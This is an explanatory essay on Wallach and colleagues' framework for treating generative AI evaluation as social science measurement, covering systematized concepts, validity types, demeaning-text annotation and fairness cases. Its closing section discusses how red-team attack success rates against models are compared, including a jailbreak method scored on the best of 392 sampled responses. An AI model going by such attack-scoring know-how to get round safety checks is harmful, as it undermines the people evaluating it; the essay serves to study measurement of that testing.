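# Evaluating generative AI as social science measurement: the framework of Wallach et al.

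## Measuring what cannot be observed: the sources of the framework

Generative AI systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots, produce text, images or computer code in response to requests. Companies, governments and researchers evaluate these systems before deciding whether to release them, what to use them for and what to fix. Many evaluations use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The result is usually a number, such as a percentage for mathematical reasoning or a rate of stereotyped replies.

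It is often unclear what such a number means. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that producing it is a problem of social science measurement. Reasoning and stereotyping are abstract, and people disagree about what the words cover. The same is true of ideology, democracy and media bias, which social scientists have measured for more than fifty years. Wallach and colleagues conclude that machine learning researchers should learn from how social scientists measure such concepts, in particular by writing down what they mean by a concept before they build a test for it. They do not suggest simply giving AI systems the tests that psychologists and teachers wrote for humans.

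The paper has twenty authors. Seventeen, including the lead author Hanna Wallach, give Microsoft Research as their affiliation; Meera Desai and Abigail Jacobs are at the University of Michigan, and Angelina Wang is at Stanford. An early version went to two workshops at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in late 2024, one on evaluating evaluations and one on the statistics of large models. The abstract for the statistics workshop, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, lists intelligence, reasoning, stereotyping and anthropomorphism among the concepts that are hard to measure. The authors posted the full paper on the preprint server arXiv in February 2025, and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published it that July. The wording became more critical between these two versions. The preprint's abstract calls the measurement tasks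 "especially difficult", which describes the subject matter, whereas in the proceedings Wallach and colleagues write that the tasks "lack sufficient scientific rigor", which faults how people have handled it.

Abstractness and disagreement cause separate problems. Because reasoning skill is abstract, a tester cannot measure it directly, like response time, but has to infer it from observable evidence, such as correct final answers or sound intermediate steps. Each inference assumes something about how the evidence relates to the skill. When people disagree about what a concept means, the tester also has to choose a definition. If one group takes mathematical reasoning to mean solving school problems and another takes it to mean contributing to research, careful testing will not settle which of them is right, and a test that suits one group may be useless to the other.

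A concept is an idea such as reasoning, need or democracy. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) call an abstract concept a construct if nobody can observe it directly. Measurement is assigning values to cases so that each value reflects the concept, and the values are called measurements. Validity is the degree to which measurements reflect the concept their users take them to reflect. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result.

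Jacobs and Wallach use a person's height to explain the difference between validity and reliability. The nth ruler reading, ĥₙ, equals the true height h plus an error εₙ, so ĥₙ = h + εₙ. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings approaches h. But on dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more. If a man adds two inches on every profile, his reports are reliable because they are consistent, but they are not valid measurements of his height because their average is still two inches too high.

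### From an idea to a score

The 2025 framework is a variant of one that two Berkeley political scientists devised for disputes about concepts like democracy. In *Measurement Validity*, Adcock and Collier (2001) complained that their field's vocabulary had become confusing, and counted 37 adjectives that scholars had attached to the word "validity". They proposed a simpler scheme with four levels, from an idea to a number.

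The top level is the background concept, the whole range of meanings people attach to a word. The second is the systematized concept, the one formulation a researcher adopts, usually with an explicit definition. The sociologist Kenneth Bollen, for instance, split political democracy into political rights and political liberties and explained how the two relate. The third level holds the indicators, by which Adcock and Collier mean any systematic procedure for scoring or classifying cases. The bottom level holds the scores. A researcher moves down the levels by choosing a definition, devising a procedure that fits it and applying the procedure to cases.

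Researchers may also move back up the levels. Odd scores may lead them to refine the indicators, modify the systematized concept, or even revisit the background concept. Adcock and Collier's example comes from Central and South America, where some civilian governments took office through fairly free elections while the armed forces kept control of whole areas of policy. These countries scored high on democracy under definitions based only on electoral procedure, which many scholars thought was wrong. Those scholars added the condition that the elected government must, to a reasonable degree, have the power to rule. Adcock and Collier call this a friendly amendment because it brought the definition closer to what its users had meant.

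Wallach and colleagues distinguish operational debates, which are about how a concept was scored, from conceptual debates, which are about how it was defined. Suppose a researcher defines democracy as competitive elections and builds an indicator that gives Mexico 5 out of 10 for the years before 2000, when the party that had long dominated the country lost the presidency and handed over power. In an operational debate, a critic might argue that the researcher misjudged how competitive Mexico's elections were. In a conceptual debate, the critic might accept that judgment but object to the definition, perhaps because it leaves out social and economic equality.

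Adcock and Collier treat disputes over a concept's definition as separate from measurement validity. They reason that a score's validity can only be judged against a definite meaning, and when a background concept has several competing meanings, the answer may differ for each. They still see a role for conceptual arguments. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether democracy reduces economic inequality has a good reason to keep equality out of the definition of democracy, since including it would assume part of the answer. But this reason for choosing a concept does not show that the scores are accurate. The choice is also limited, because scholars in a field share a fairly stable set of meanings, and anyone who departs from it risks being dismissed or misunderstood.

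Validity also depends on where researchers use a measure. Adcock and Collier cite a five-country study that used party membership as one measure of political participation. Membership meant roughly the same thing in four of the countries but something different in the United States, so the researchers used involvement in election campaigns there instead. Wallach and colleagues apply the same caution to AI, where an instrument shown to work in one setting needs to be checked again before researchers rely on it in another.

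Some political scientists have criticized the framework, and Adcock answered some of them in a commentary for Collier's *Working with Concepts* (2026). He stands by the distinction between background and systematized concepts, and by the advice to defend a definition by its use for the research at hand. The critics he answers come from interpretive social science, which studies how people understand their own actions. One of them, Frederic Schaffer, objects that researchers who tailor a concept to their own purposes ignore the meanings that matter to the people they study. Adcock replies that Schaffer groups together scholars who disagree with one another. But he concedes that measurement validity is not an appropriate standard for interpretive research, whose practitioners tend not to think of themselves as measuring anything.

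Schaffer's worry also applies to AI evaluation, where an engineer's definition of demeaning language may miss what the people targeted by such language find demeaning. Wallach and colleagues want those people to help debate the concept before anyone writes annotation guidelines or trains a classifier. Unlike Adcock and Collier, they argue that evidence about validity should inform the choice of definition as well as judgments of the instrument's quality. Their other changes are mostly to vocabulary. They call scores "measurements" and scoring procedures "measurement instruments", and use "indicators" for the variables that those procedures record.

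### When the measure and the concept come apart

Jacobs and Wallach had brought social science measurement to computing four years earlier, in a paper about fairness. They start from the measurement model, a statistical model that links a construct to observable data. A simple one treats income as a stand-in for socioeconomic status (s = i), so it ranks an artist with a fortune and a small income below a salaried clerk. Income itself also takes care to measure. Britain's Universal Credit benefit totaled wages over a rolling month, so a claimant paid £1,000 on March 30 and again on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits.

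Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms researchers had blamed on biased data or careless deployment come directly from mismatches between a construct and the way a system operationalizes it. Their best example is from health care. American health systems run programs that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and they use software to pick the patients. Ideally, the software would pick the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is hard to estimate, so the health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and the developers use the cost of care as a proxy for need.

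In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used software product by analyzing the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software did not use race, and comparing its predictions with actual costs would have revealed little wrong, because they were about equally accurate for both groups. Among the 5 percent of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year on average and White patients $34,059.

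When the researchers compared the scores with patients' health, they found that Black patients at the score that triggered automatic selection for the program had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, for reasons that probably include poorer access to care and lower trust in doctors. Software that predicts cost accurately will therefore understate Black patients' needs. Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those the software selected automatically (18 percent in Jacobs and Wallach). In a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the gap in health closed, their share rose to 46.5 percent.

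Jacobs and Wallach find the 18 percent figure surprising because Black Americans' health is so much worse on average, but the figure alone is weak evidence, since Black patients made up about 12 percent of the hospital sample. The stronger evidence is the comparison of patients with equal scores, together with an experiment in which Obermeyer and colleagues trained new predictors on the same data by the same method and varied only the outcome to predict. The highest-risk group was 14.1 percent Black when the outcome was total cost and 26.7 percent Black when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer later confirmed the bias on more than 3.5 million patients, and a new target that combined predicted cost with predicted health reduced it by 86 percent on one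 measure. These results show about as clearly as one could ask that the choice of proxy caused the harm, but they concern one product, and the broader claim about "many" harms rests on a handful of such cases.

Jacobs and Wallach illustrate a failure of reliability with the value-added models that many American school districts use to rate teachers. These models estimate a teacher's effectiveness from changes in students' test scores. In an example from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, Tim Clifford, a New York City middle school teacher with more than 26 years of experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge that measurements can differ over time because the thing being measured has changed, as when adults get shorter with age. But a veteran teacher is very unlikely to go from nearly the worst to nearly the best in twelve months.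 Measuring how unstable a model is in general would take the scores of many teachers over several years. Still, comparing Clifford's two scores was enough to see that something was wrong, whereas researchers found the fault in the health-care software only by bringing in diagnoses and laboratory results.

### Arguments about fairness

Jacobs and Wallach then apply the same reasoning to fairness, which is also a construct, and one people have argued over for millennia. Computer scientists have proposed many mathematical definitions of fairness and debated which is best. Jacobs and Wallach contend that these debates, which appear to be about formulas, are really about what fairness means.

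The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. The journalist Julia Angwin and her colleagues showed that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants as low-risk more often than Black defendants. Northpointe, which makes the tool, answered that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups, because the same proportion of Black and white defendants with that rating went on to reoffend. Angwin's team applied a standard that researchers call error-rate balance, while Northpointe applied one called predictive parity.

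Several researchers then proved that a tool like COMPAS cannot meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and 60 people in group A and 30 in group B reoffend. Suppose also that the tool flags two-thirds of the reoffenders in each group, and that 80 percent of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
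|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 60 | 30 |
| People the tool flags | 50 | 25 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 40 | 20 |
| Flagged and do not reoffend | 10 | 5 |
| Share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags | 10 of 40 (25%) | 5 of 70 (7%) |

Flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both groups, so the tool has predictive parity. Yet a person who will not reoffend is more than three times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Both sides can accept every figure in the table and still disagree about whether the tool is fair, and more data would not settle the disagreement. In this example, at least, Jacobs and Wallach seem to be right that the argument is about values. They add that conducting it in mathematics excludes the people with the most at stake, including defendants, who might have a lot to say about which kind of error matters more.

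COMPAS also raises an operational debate. Its documentation defines recidivism as a new arrest within two years, but arrests are an imperfect measure of crime because police arrest some people who have done nothing and never catch others who have committed crimes. Where Black neighborhoods are policed more heavily, the scores will reflect that pattern, whichever standard of fairness a court prefers.

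## The four levels, worked through on one example

Wallach and colleagues explain their framework with the running example of measuring how much text that demeans social groups appears in the outputs of a system built on a large language model. The background concept covers every social group and everything people mean by demeaning one. The three steps down from it are systematization (choosing an explicit definition), operationalization (building the instrument) and application (using the instrument on a dataset). A further process, interrogation, checks whether the results are valid.

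### Deciding what counts as demeaning

The evaluators first choose groups, for example women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then a definition of demeaning text. Wallach and colleagues try one from Su Lin Blodgett, a co-author, under which text is demeaning if it has "dehumanizing or offensive associations" or otherwise threatens people's sense of security or dignity. Two careful readers could still disagree about which sentences threaten someone's dignity, so the evaluators need to connect the definition to something easier to observe.

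For this, they draw on research in fields such as social psychology, sociolinguistics and anthropology, where scholars often define demeaning text by its linguistic patterns. These can include equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease, or calling for its members to be treated like animals. Wallach and colleagues take the patterns from work by several of their co-authors. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) starts from the philosopher J. L. Austin's account of what people do by speaking. "Can you pass the salt?" has a wording, a purpose (a request) and effects, which may include someone passing the salt. Corvi and colleagues define a system's behavior by purpose and harm by effects. Since software has no intentions, they take the purpose to be whatever a human reader would understand it to be.

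This distinction affects what an evaluator can measure from outputs alone. An evaluator can look for demeaning sentences in a transcript. But some lists of harms also include people taking less part in public debate, and Corvi and colleagues point out that detecting this would probably require studying human behavior over time.

Their taxonomy has twenty demeaning patterns, which they group by what the text does to its target. It may stigmatize people, cast them as outsiders, reduce them to a single trait or dehumanize them. For each pattern they choose to include, the evaluators define an indicator, which here is the number of times the pattern occurs in an output. If xᵢₖ is the count of pattern k in output i, and there are K patterns, the extent of demeaning text in that output is

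dᵢ = xᵢ₁ + xᵢ₂ + … + xᵢK

and the total for a set of outputs is the sum of the dᵢ. The rule for combining the counts belongs to the systematized concept as much as the list of patterns does. Plain addition gives every occurrence the same weight, so a remark that older people are like rusty machines counts as much as a call to treat disabled people like animals. Evaluators who think this is wrong could use weights, but they would have to defend the ones they chose.

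At this point the evaluators have a definition but have not decided who will read the outputs or how. Wallach and colleagues want the people affected to join the debate at this stage, and some later work tries this. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) observe that evaluators have consulted experts such as psychologists and linguists, but little research explains how to turn a community's knowledge into a systematized concept. They bring community members into that step and then have an AI model judge images against the result. In *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026) instead ask stakeholders to check and refine an existing concept of erasure, which roughly means failing to recognize that a group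 exists.

All this is slow, which is one reason evaluators often skip it. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could write a first draft. They had OpenAI's o3 model fill in a form of sentence patterns with slots. For example, one pattern for hate-based rhetoric is text that refers to a target group and conveys a hateful expression toward it, with lists of possible groups and expressions. They tried this with a single prompt and with several AI agents that reviewed literature, played a panel of experts and criticized successive drafts.

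An expert then compared both drafts with a version the researchers had derived from a published paper. For hate-based rhetoric, the expert gave all three versions 1 out of 5 for clarity. One draft defined its target groups by a list of protected characteristics, but left some of them out of the slot and added migration status, which was not in the definition. For a second concept, digital empathy, another expert gave the single-prompt draft 4, the agents' draft 1 and the version from the literature 2. The evidence is thin because only one expert scored each concept and both experts were co-authors. The published papers were also not written to fit the form, and models newer than o3, which dates from 2025, may do better. Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether any draft led to better annotation, and they recommend AI drafts only as a starting point for people to revise.

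### Turning the definition into an instrument

The evaluators now need human annotators or an automated system to count the patterns. For human annotators, Wallach and colleagues suggest sociolinguists, who are trained to recognize linguistic patterns, or members of the chosen groups, who know such language from experience. Crowdworkers would probably cost least but may need more training. All annotators need guidelines that name the groups and define each pattern, with examples, counterexamples and notes on how the pattern looks in different contexts. The evaluators also have to set up a workflow, train the annotators and run pilot studies to find instructions that people interpret differently.

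Corvi and colleagues advise choosing the annotator before writing the guidelines, because a crowdworker and a language model acting as judge will need different instructions. They also warn that some words in the patterns, such as "animal" and "inanimate object", need their own definitions. For instance, the guidelines might have to specify whether calling a brave woman a lioness equates her with an animal.

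They reexamine FairPrism, a dataset of 5,000 prompts and AI-generated responses that Eve Fleisig and colleagues built in 2023, to show what happens with looser instructions. FairPrism's guidelines define demeaning text as text that insults, disrespects or damages the reputation of a group or of someone who may be assumed to belong to it. Annotators also rate how demeaning a text is. The definition does not clearly cover commands, and annotators disagreed about one, "Keep your daughters locked up!" Corvi and colleagues classify it as advocating that a group be treated like children or animals, which is a pattern in their taxonomy. Another text compares women to Ferraris that the speaker admires but will never own. FairPrism classes it as neither stereotyping nor demeaning, whereas Corvi and colleagues class it as both.

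Corvi and colleagues expect annotators to agree more often when they look for specific patterns than when they rate how demeaning a text is. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it with annotators. Annotators would still need some judgment to identify the patterns. For example, the researchers' reading of the command about daughters depends on taking "daughters" to stand for young women in general.

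The last part of the instrument is a procedure for combining the annotations. Here it only adds counts, but if several people read each output, the evaluators also need a rule for when those readers' counts differ.

Like Adcock and Collier, Wallach and colleagues expect evaluators to revise earlier steps, for example by refining the definition when a pattern proves too expensive to annotate. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a study of how data scientists construct the variables they predict, cites several studies in which evaluators of generative AI needed repeated rounds to reconcile their idea of a criterion with their measurements. Such revision is often sensible, but a company that revises its definition after seeing the scores could choose one that favors its own product. A dated record of each change and the reason for it would help outsiders judge whether the revision was justified.

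### Adding a pattern

Suppose evaluators apply a finished instrument to 1,000 outputs from each of two systems, A and B (all figures here are invented). The instrument covers three patterns, and annotators find 15 occurrences in system A's outputs and 12 in system B's, so A looks worse. Members of the chosen groups then object that the list leaves out calling people with disabilities "inspirational", an omission that Wallach and colleagues use as an example. The evaluators add the pattern and have annotators reread the same outputs.

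| Pattern | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Equates a group with an animal | 12 | 4 |
| Equates a group with an object | 3 | 4 |
| Equates a group with a disease | 0 | 4 |
| **Total, three patterns** | **15** | **12** |
| Calls people with disabilities "inspirational" | 2 | 9 |
| **Total, four patterns** | **17** | **21** |

Now system B looks worse, although neither system's output has changed. The annotators may have counted correctly both times. Recounting will not settle whether the new pattern belongs in the total, because that is a conceptual question.

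The research literature does not quite settle the question either. Corvi and colleagues list glorifying a group as a demeaning pattern, and their example is calling its members "so brave in the face of so much adversity". But they also mention a form of stereotyping called "inspiration porn", a critical term for stories that hold up disabled people as inspiring. In their scheme, stereotyping treats a trait as a mark of being a genuine member of the group, while demeaning language sets a group apart without doing so. An evaluator who classed system B's nine remarks as stereotyping and not demeaning could leave them out, and system A would again have the higher total.

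Weights can reverse the order too. If each comparison with an animal counted double, the totals over four patterns would be 29 for system A and 25 for system B. Evaluators can publish the count for each pattern so that readers who prefer another list or other weights can work out their own totals.

The totals also do not show how many outputs contain demeaning text. System A's 12 comparisons with animals might all come from one long output or from 12 separate ones. A company worried about how many users will see such text would do better to measure prevalence, the share of outputs with at least one occurrence.

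### Choosing which outputs to measure

Before counting anything, the evaluators have to decide where the 1,000 outputs come from. The population is the full set of outputs that the measurements are meant to describe, and the sampling design is the method for selecting some of them. Wallach and colleagues discuss both in an appendix because the framework they adapted does not normally cover them. Social scientists often start with an existing dataset, whereas people who evaluate generative AI usually have to create one.

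The right population depends on the purpose. To find out whether a typical user is more likely to encounter demeaning or stereotyping text, evaluators need outputs from typical use. They could sample these at random from one period, provided people use the system in much the same way at other times. Engineers building safeguards may learn more from adversarial use, in which people try to make the system misbehave. A system might produce hundreds of demeaning replies in adversarial use and almost none in typical use, and both results could be correct.

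Establishing what typical use is also takes some care. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, note that research on algorithmic fairness has traditionally focused on institutional decisions such as screening résumés. People who use chatbots are more likely to want help writing a résumé, or entertainment. A test built around hiring decisions would therefore miss much of what a chatbot's users experience.

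An unreleased system has no typical outputs to sample. Wallach and colleagues explain that what users type depends on the system's previous responses, so evaluators cannot simply feed the new system prompts written for an existing chatbot. Someone who asks a follow-up question after a vague answer might not need to ask it after a clear one, so the borrowed conversation soon stops making sense. Evaluators increasingly simulate users instead, but they then need evidence that the simulated users behave as the real ones will.

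### Specifying the whole task

Fourteen of the paper's twenty authors had already made the population part of the framework. In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) write every evaluation in the form "measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]". An evaluation of an AI tutor, for example, might measure average performance in mathematics on questions from a Korean standardized exam. They argue that evaluators should systematize, operationalize and apply all four elements, because a vague population or amount can undermine a measurement as easily as a vague concept can.

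Wallach et al.'s main example is ChatSearch, a hypothetical conversational search engine. Red teamers, who attack a system to find its faults, have shown that it can produce stereotyping and demeaning responses, and the product team wants to know how big the problem is. The team sets out to measure the prevalence of stereotyping in ChatSearch's responses to user queries from typical interactions. This goal leaves out demeaning responses, which would need a separate measurement.

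The concept is stereotyping, which the team would define and then turn into annotation procedures, much as in the demeaning-text example. The instances are responses, but the team has to decide whether annotators see each response alone or with the query. A reply such as "Yes, they usually are" looks harmless until the reader sees the question. The population is typical use after release, and the sampling design has to match it. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that a team sampling from red-team attacks instead would probably vastly overestimate the prevalence.

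For the amount, Wallach et al. borrow a distinction from statistics. The target parameter is the quantity the team wants to know, such as the share of all typical responses that stereotype someone. An estimator is a method for calculating that quantity from a sample. Separating them lets the team correct for an unrepresentative sample. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 1 percent of real queries concern disability, but the team draws half of its 1,000 sampled responses from such queries to see enough of them. Annotators find stereotyping in 25 of the 500 responses about disability and in 5 of the other 500. The raw rate is 3 percent. Weighting each half by its share of real use gives 0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 1%, or about 1 percent. The correction depends on knowing how common each kind of query is, so it would be hard to apply to red-team attacks, which may have no counterpart in ordinary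 use.

The differences between the scores of systems A and B could also be due to chance. If occurrences are independent, the difference between two counts of around 20 would typically vary by about 6 from one sample to the next. System B's lead of 4 over the four patterns is smaller than that, and so was system A's earlier lead of 3. The change of definition fully explains why the order reversed in these outputs, but neither order is good evidence of how the systems compare in general.

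Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme sets out what evaluators need to specify but not how to do it. They note that fully defining a complex concept or describing a sampling design might take several pages. They consider it a major limitation that the scheme does not help a team formulate the task, so the ChatSearch team could follow every step and still measure the wrong thing. They admit that revising earlier choices in light of later findings falls well short of solving this problem. The scheme also gives no guidance on how to interpret results or make decisions based on them. If stereotyping turned up in 1 percent of typical responses, the team would still have to judge whether that was too much to release the product.

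## Seven ways to question a measurement

Suppose the ChatSearch team finds stereotyping in 1 percent of typical responses. The team needs to know whether that figure is right before acting on it, and has no known correct figure to compare it with. Engineers usually check an instrument against a dataset that people have labeled with what they believe are the correct answers. But labels for an abstract concept are measurements too, and the labelers may have had a different definition in mind. Wallach and colleagues consider this check too narrow and recommend seven kinds of evidence about validity, which Jacobs and Wallach had brought together from political science, education and psychology.

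| Kind of validity | What it asks | A test on demeaning text |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the definition, the instrument and the measurements look reasonable? | Ask a colleague to read the list of patterns and the guidelines. |
| Content | Does the definition capture the important parts of the concept, and does the instrument follow the definition? | Ask members of the chosen groups which patterns are missing. |
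| Convergent | Do the measurements resemble those from validated instruments for the same or a similar concept? | Compare the annotators' counts with those of a classifier trained to find the same patterns. |
| Discriminant | Do the measurements differ from those of different concepts? | Check that text that is merely hostile gets a low count. |
| Hypothesis | Do the measurements support what people already know about the concept? | See whether the counts confirm that demeaning text is a common source of user complaints. |
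| Predictive | Do the measurements predict related facts that the instrument does not record? | See whether the counts predict which prompts mentioned the chosen groups. |
| Consequential | How does the measuring affect people? | Find out whether a filter based on the counts would block disabled users who want advice on writing about their lives. |

Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree. Wallach and colleagues call how much evidence is enough one of the trickiest questions, and they have no definite answer. They ask for more evidence when the stakes are higher, and they want evaluators to publish the definition, instrument and checks with every measurement.

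### Checking the definition and the instrument

Face validity is the easiest to check but provides the weakest evidence. A colleague might notice that the list of patterns contains no common slurs, which is a problem with the definition, or that the procedure for combining annotations ignores each annotator's expertise, which is a problem with the instrument. Jacobs and Wallach treat face validity as a minimum, since measurements that look absurd are unlikely to pass other tests. But they also think COMPAS scores would probably look plausible to most people.

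Contestedness and substantive validity are two of the three parts of content validity. Contestedness is whether people disagree about the concept. For example, members of the chosen groups might reject the focus on particular linguistic patterns. Substantive validity is whether the definition includes all the relevant observable signs and nothing else, and whether the instrument records those signs as defined. The definition is faulty if it leaves "inspirational" off the list of patterns, and the instrument is faulty if its guidelines misdescribe a listed pattern.

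Structural validity concerns the rule for combining the indicators. Simple addition may be the wrong rule, or the software may not follow it. Wallach and colleagues imagine an audit that finds a bug leaving one pattern out of the sum. In the invented figures for systems A and B, omitting the disease pattern would cut B's three-pattern total from 12 to 8 and leave A's at 15. Members of the chosen groups are well placed to criticize the definition, but few could find that bug. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that people who know the concept well often find instruments hard to examine.

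### Comparing the measurements with other evidence

Convergent validity involves a dilemma, as Jacobs and Wallach note, because people distrust a new measure that differs from an established one but hardly need one that gives identical results. Measures can also agree because they share the same fault. COMPAS scores, for example, would probably agree with those of other tools that treat arrests as a stand-in for crimes.

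Discriminant validity allows some overlap between measurements of demeaning text and negative sentiment, since demeaning text is often hostile. The most informative outputs are those that fit only one of the two concepts. "This recipe is disgusting" is negative but demeans no social group. Praising disabled people for their bravery is warm in tone, but Corvi and colleagues count it as demeaning. An instrument that flagged the recipe comment as demeaning but not the praise would probably be measuring sentiment.

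Jacobs and Wallach admit that the line between hypothesis validity and predictive validity is not always clear, and some researchers merge them. Both tests rely on an assumption about the world. If the counts of demeaning text are unrelated to complaints, the instrument may be poor, or users may rarely complain. Adcock and Collier also warn against circular reasoning. A team that has assumed a link with complaints to validate its instrument cannot then use the instrument to prove that link.

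The seven kinds of evidence overlap, so evaluators should not simply count how many tests an instrument passes. For example, Jacobs and Wallach list the same fault, using health-care costs as a stand-in for health-care needs, under content, discriminant, predictive and consequential validity.

### Finding where the fault lies

Suppose annotators find 15 demeaning patterns in a set of outputs and a classifier finds 40 in the same set. If both are meant to detect the same patterns, they share a systematized concept, so at least one is miscounting and the fault is in the operationalization. If the classifier is meant to detect offensive text in general, the systematized concepts differ, and the gap could come from the definitions, miscounting or both.

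Wallach and colleagues use the same reasoning when measurements fail to support a hypothesis. Evaluators can test the hypothesis again with a second instrument built on the same definition. If the second instrument supports the hypothesis, the first is probably at fault. If neither does, the definition becomes more suspect, but the instruments might still share a flaw. For example, a classifier trained on the annotators' labels would tend to repeat their mistakes. Two teams may also read a vague definition differently, and so only appear to share a systematized concept.

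Measurements of AI capabilities are a current example, though not one Wallach and colleagues use. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that combines results from many benchmarks. The group also has models do some of its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standard it applies to people. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models this way, including the two that top the index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six met Epoch's standard for employees.

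The index reflects success on benchmark tasks, while the grading reflects whether Epoch would accept the work from its staff. These are different systematized concepts, so a model can lead on one and fall short on the other without either measurement being faulty. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give reasons why benchmark scores can diverge from performance on real work. Benchmarks often cover only tasks that are easy to grade, which narrows the concept. Developers also sometimes train models to the benchmark, which makes the score a worse sign of the skill. To check for errors in the grading alone, Epoch could have other people grade the same work by the same rubric.

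A single index can also hide a difference between concepts. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that, among slightly older models, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it 164 to 167 on software engineering.

### When measuring does harm

Consequential validity covers the effects of every step. Members of the chosen groups may feel excluded if nobody consulted them about the definition. Groups the evaluators did not choose may get less protection. Annotators may burn out after too many pilot studies, or suffer from reading distressing text for low pay. The idea comes from the psychologist Samuel Messick, who argued in 1987 that the consequences of a measurement are fundamental to its validity. Jacobs and Wallach explain that measurements can change how people understand the concept being measured, so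 the values behind them matter.

These effects deserve attention, but they may not all concern validity. An accurate count of demeaning text remains accurate even if a company uses it to build a clumsy filter. Annotators' exhaustion is bad in itself, but it makes the counts less valid only if tired annotators make more mistakes. If evaluators report accuracy and harm separately, readers can more easily tell whether to fix the instrument or stop using it.

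### What changed from the earlier versions

Adcock and Collier described three types of validation in 2001. The first examines content, the second compares indicators with one another, and the third tests scores against well-established causal hypotheses. All three assess whether scores reflect the systematized concept. Wallach and her co-authors kept this focus in the 2024 workshop version, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, which already listed all seven kinds of validity but only as tools for operational debates. In 2025 they applied the seven kinds to conceptual debates as well and made interrogation a separate process.

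The change lets critics challenge the validity of a measurement because its definition is bad. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a deliberately absurd example in which an evaluator defines an unsafe response as one that contains the word "hibiscus". A program could count such responses without error. Adcock and Collier could call the definition foolish, but on their account the measurements would still be valid. Under the 2025 framework, a critic can say that the evaluation lacks content validity. The framework also gives people affected by a system a recognized way to submit evidence, where previously they could only say they disagreed.

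The drawback is that "valid" now has two meanings. It can mean that the instrument fits the definition or that the definition fits what people mean by the concept. Where people mean incompatible things, no definition will fit them all. If some disabled people find "inspirational" condescending and others welcome it, they will reach opposite verdicts on the same list of patterns. Adcock and Collier kept disputes over definitions out of validity to avoid this situation. Comparing counts based on two definitions helps little, because a mismatch does not show which definition is better. Evaluators can limit the confusion by stating whether each finding concerns the definition or the instrument.

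In 2021, Jacobs and Wallach separated a construct from its operationalization and asked researchers to say which understanding of the construct they were using. The later framework makes that understanding a separate product, called the systematized concept. The 2021 examples are mostly models that score people, such as teachers, patients and defendants, whereas Wallach and colleagues measure the behavior of AI systems. An evaluator can run an AI system a thousand times but cannot make a teacher repeat a school year, so repeating a measurement is much easier in the new setting.

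It is therefore odd that the 2025 paper has no separate account of reliability or measurement error, since Jacobs and Wallach covered both. The 2024 version defined operational debates as being about whether measurements are "reliable and valid", but the 2025 paper drops "reliable". Jacobs and Wallach left out agreement between annotators, which they thought less relevant to quantitative methods, but it is very relevant to the demeaning-text instrument because human readers supply every count. Wallach and colleagues recommend pilot studies to uncover disagreements, but they do not explain how to quantify them or how much disagreement is tolerable. An evaluator could work through all seven kinds of validity and still publish totals that would change with a new group of annotators or a second run of the same prompts.

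### Comparing attack success rates

Error matters a great deal when people use measurements to rank systems. Red teamers often report an attack success rate, the share of adversarial test goals on which a judge, either a person or a program, decides that the system misbehaved. Chouldechova and colleagues, including Wallach, argue (2026) that comparisons of these rates often fail to support conclusions about which system is safer or which attack works better. They say a comparison is meaningful if the rates estimate comparable quantities and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity.

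Testers often break the first condition by counting attempts differently. If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Over 392 attempts, a 1 percent chance per attempt becomes 98 percent, and a 0.1 percent chance becomes about 32 percent.

The number 392 comes from a comparison by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who reported success rates of 89 percent for their own method and 31 percent for a rival. They scored their own method on the most promising of 392 responses to each request, but the rival on only one. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. Both rates can be useful, since a company may worry about persistent attackers as well as casual ones. But the gap between them is poor evidence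 that one method is better, even if the judge never made a mistake.

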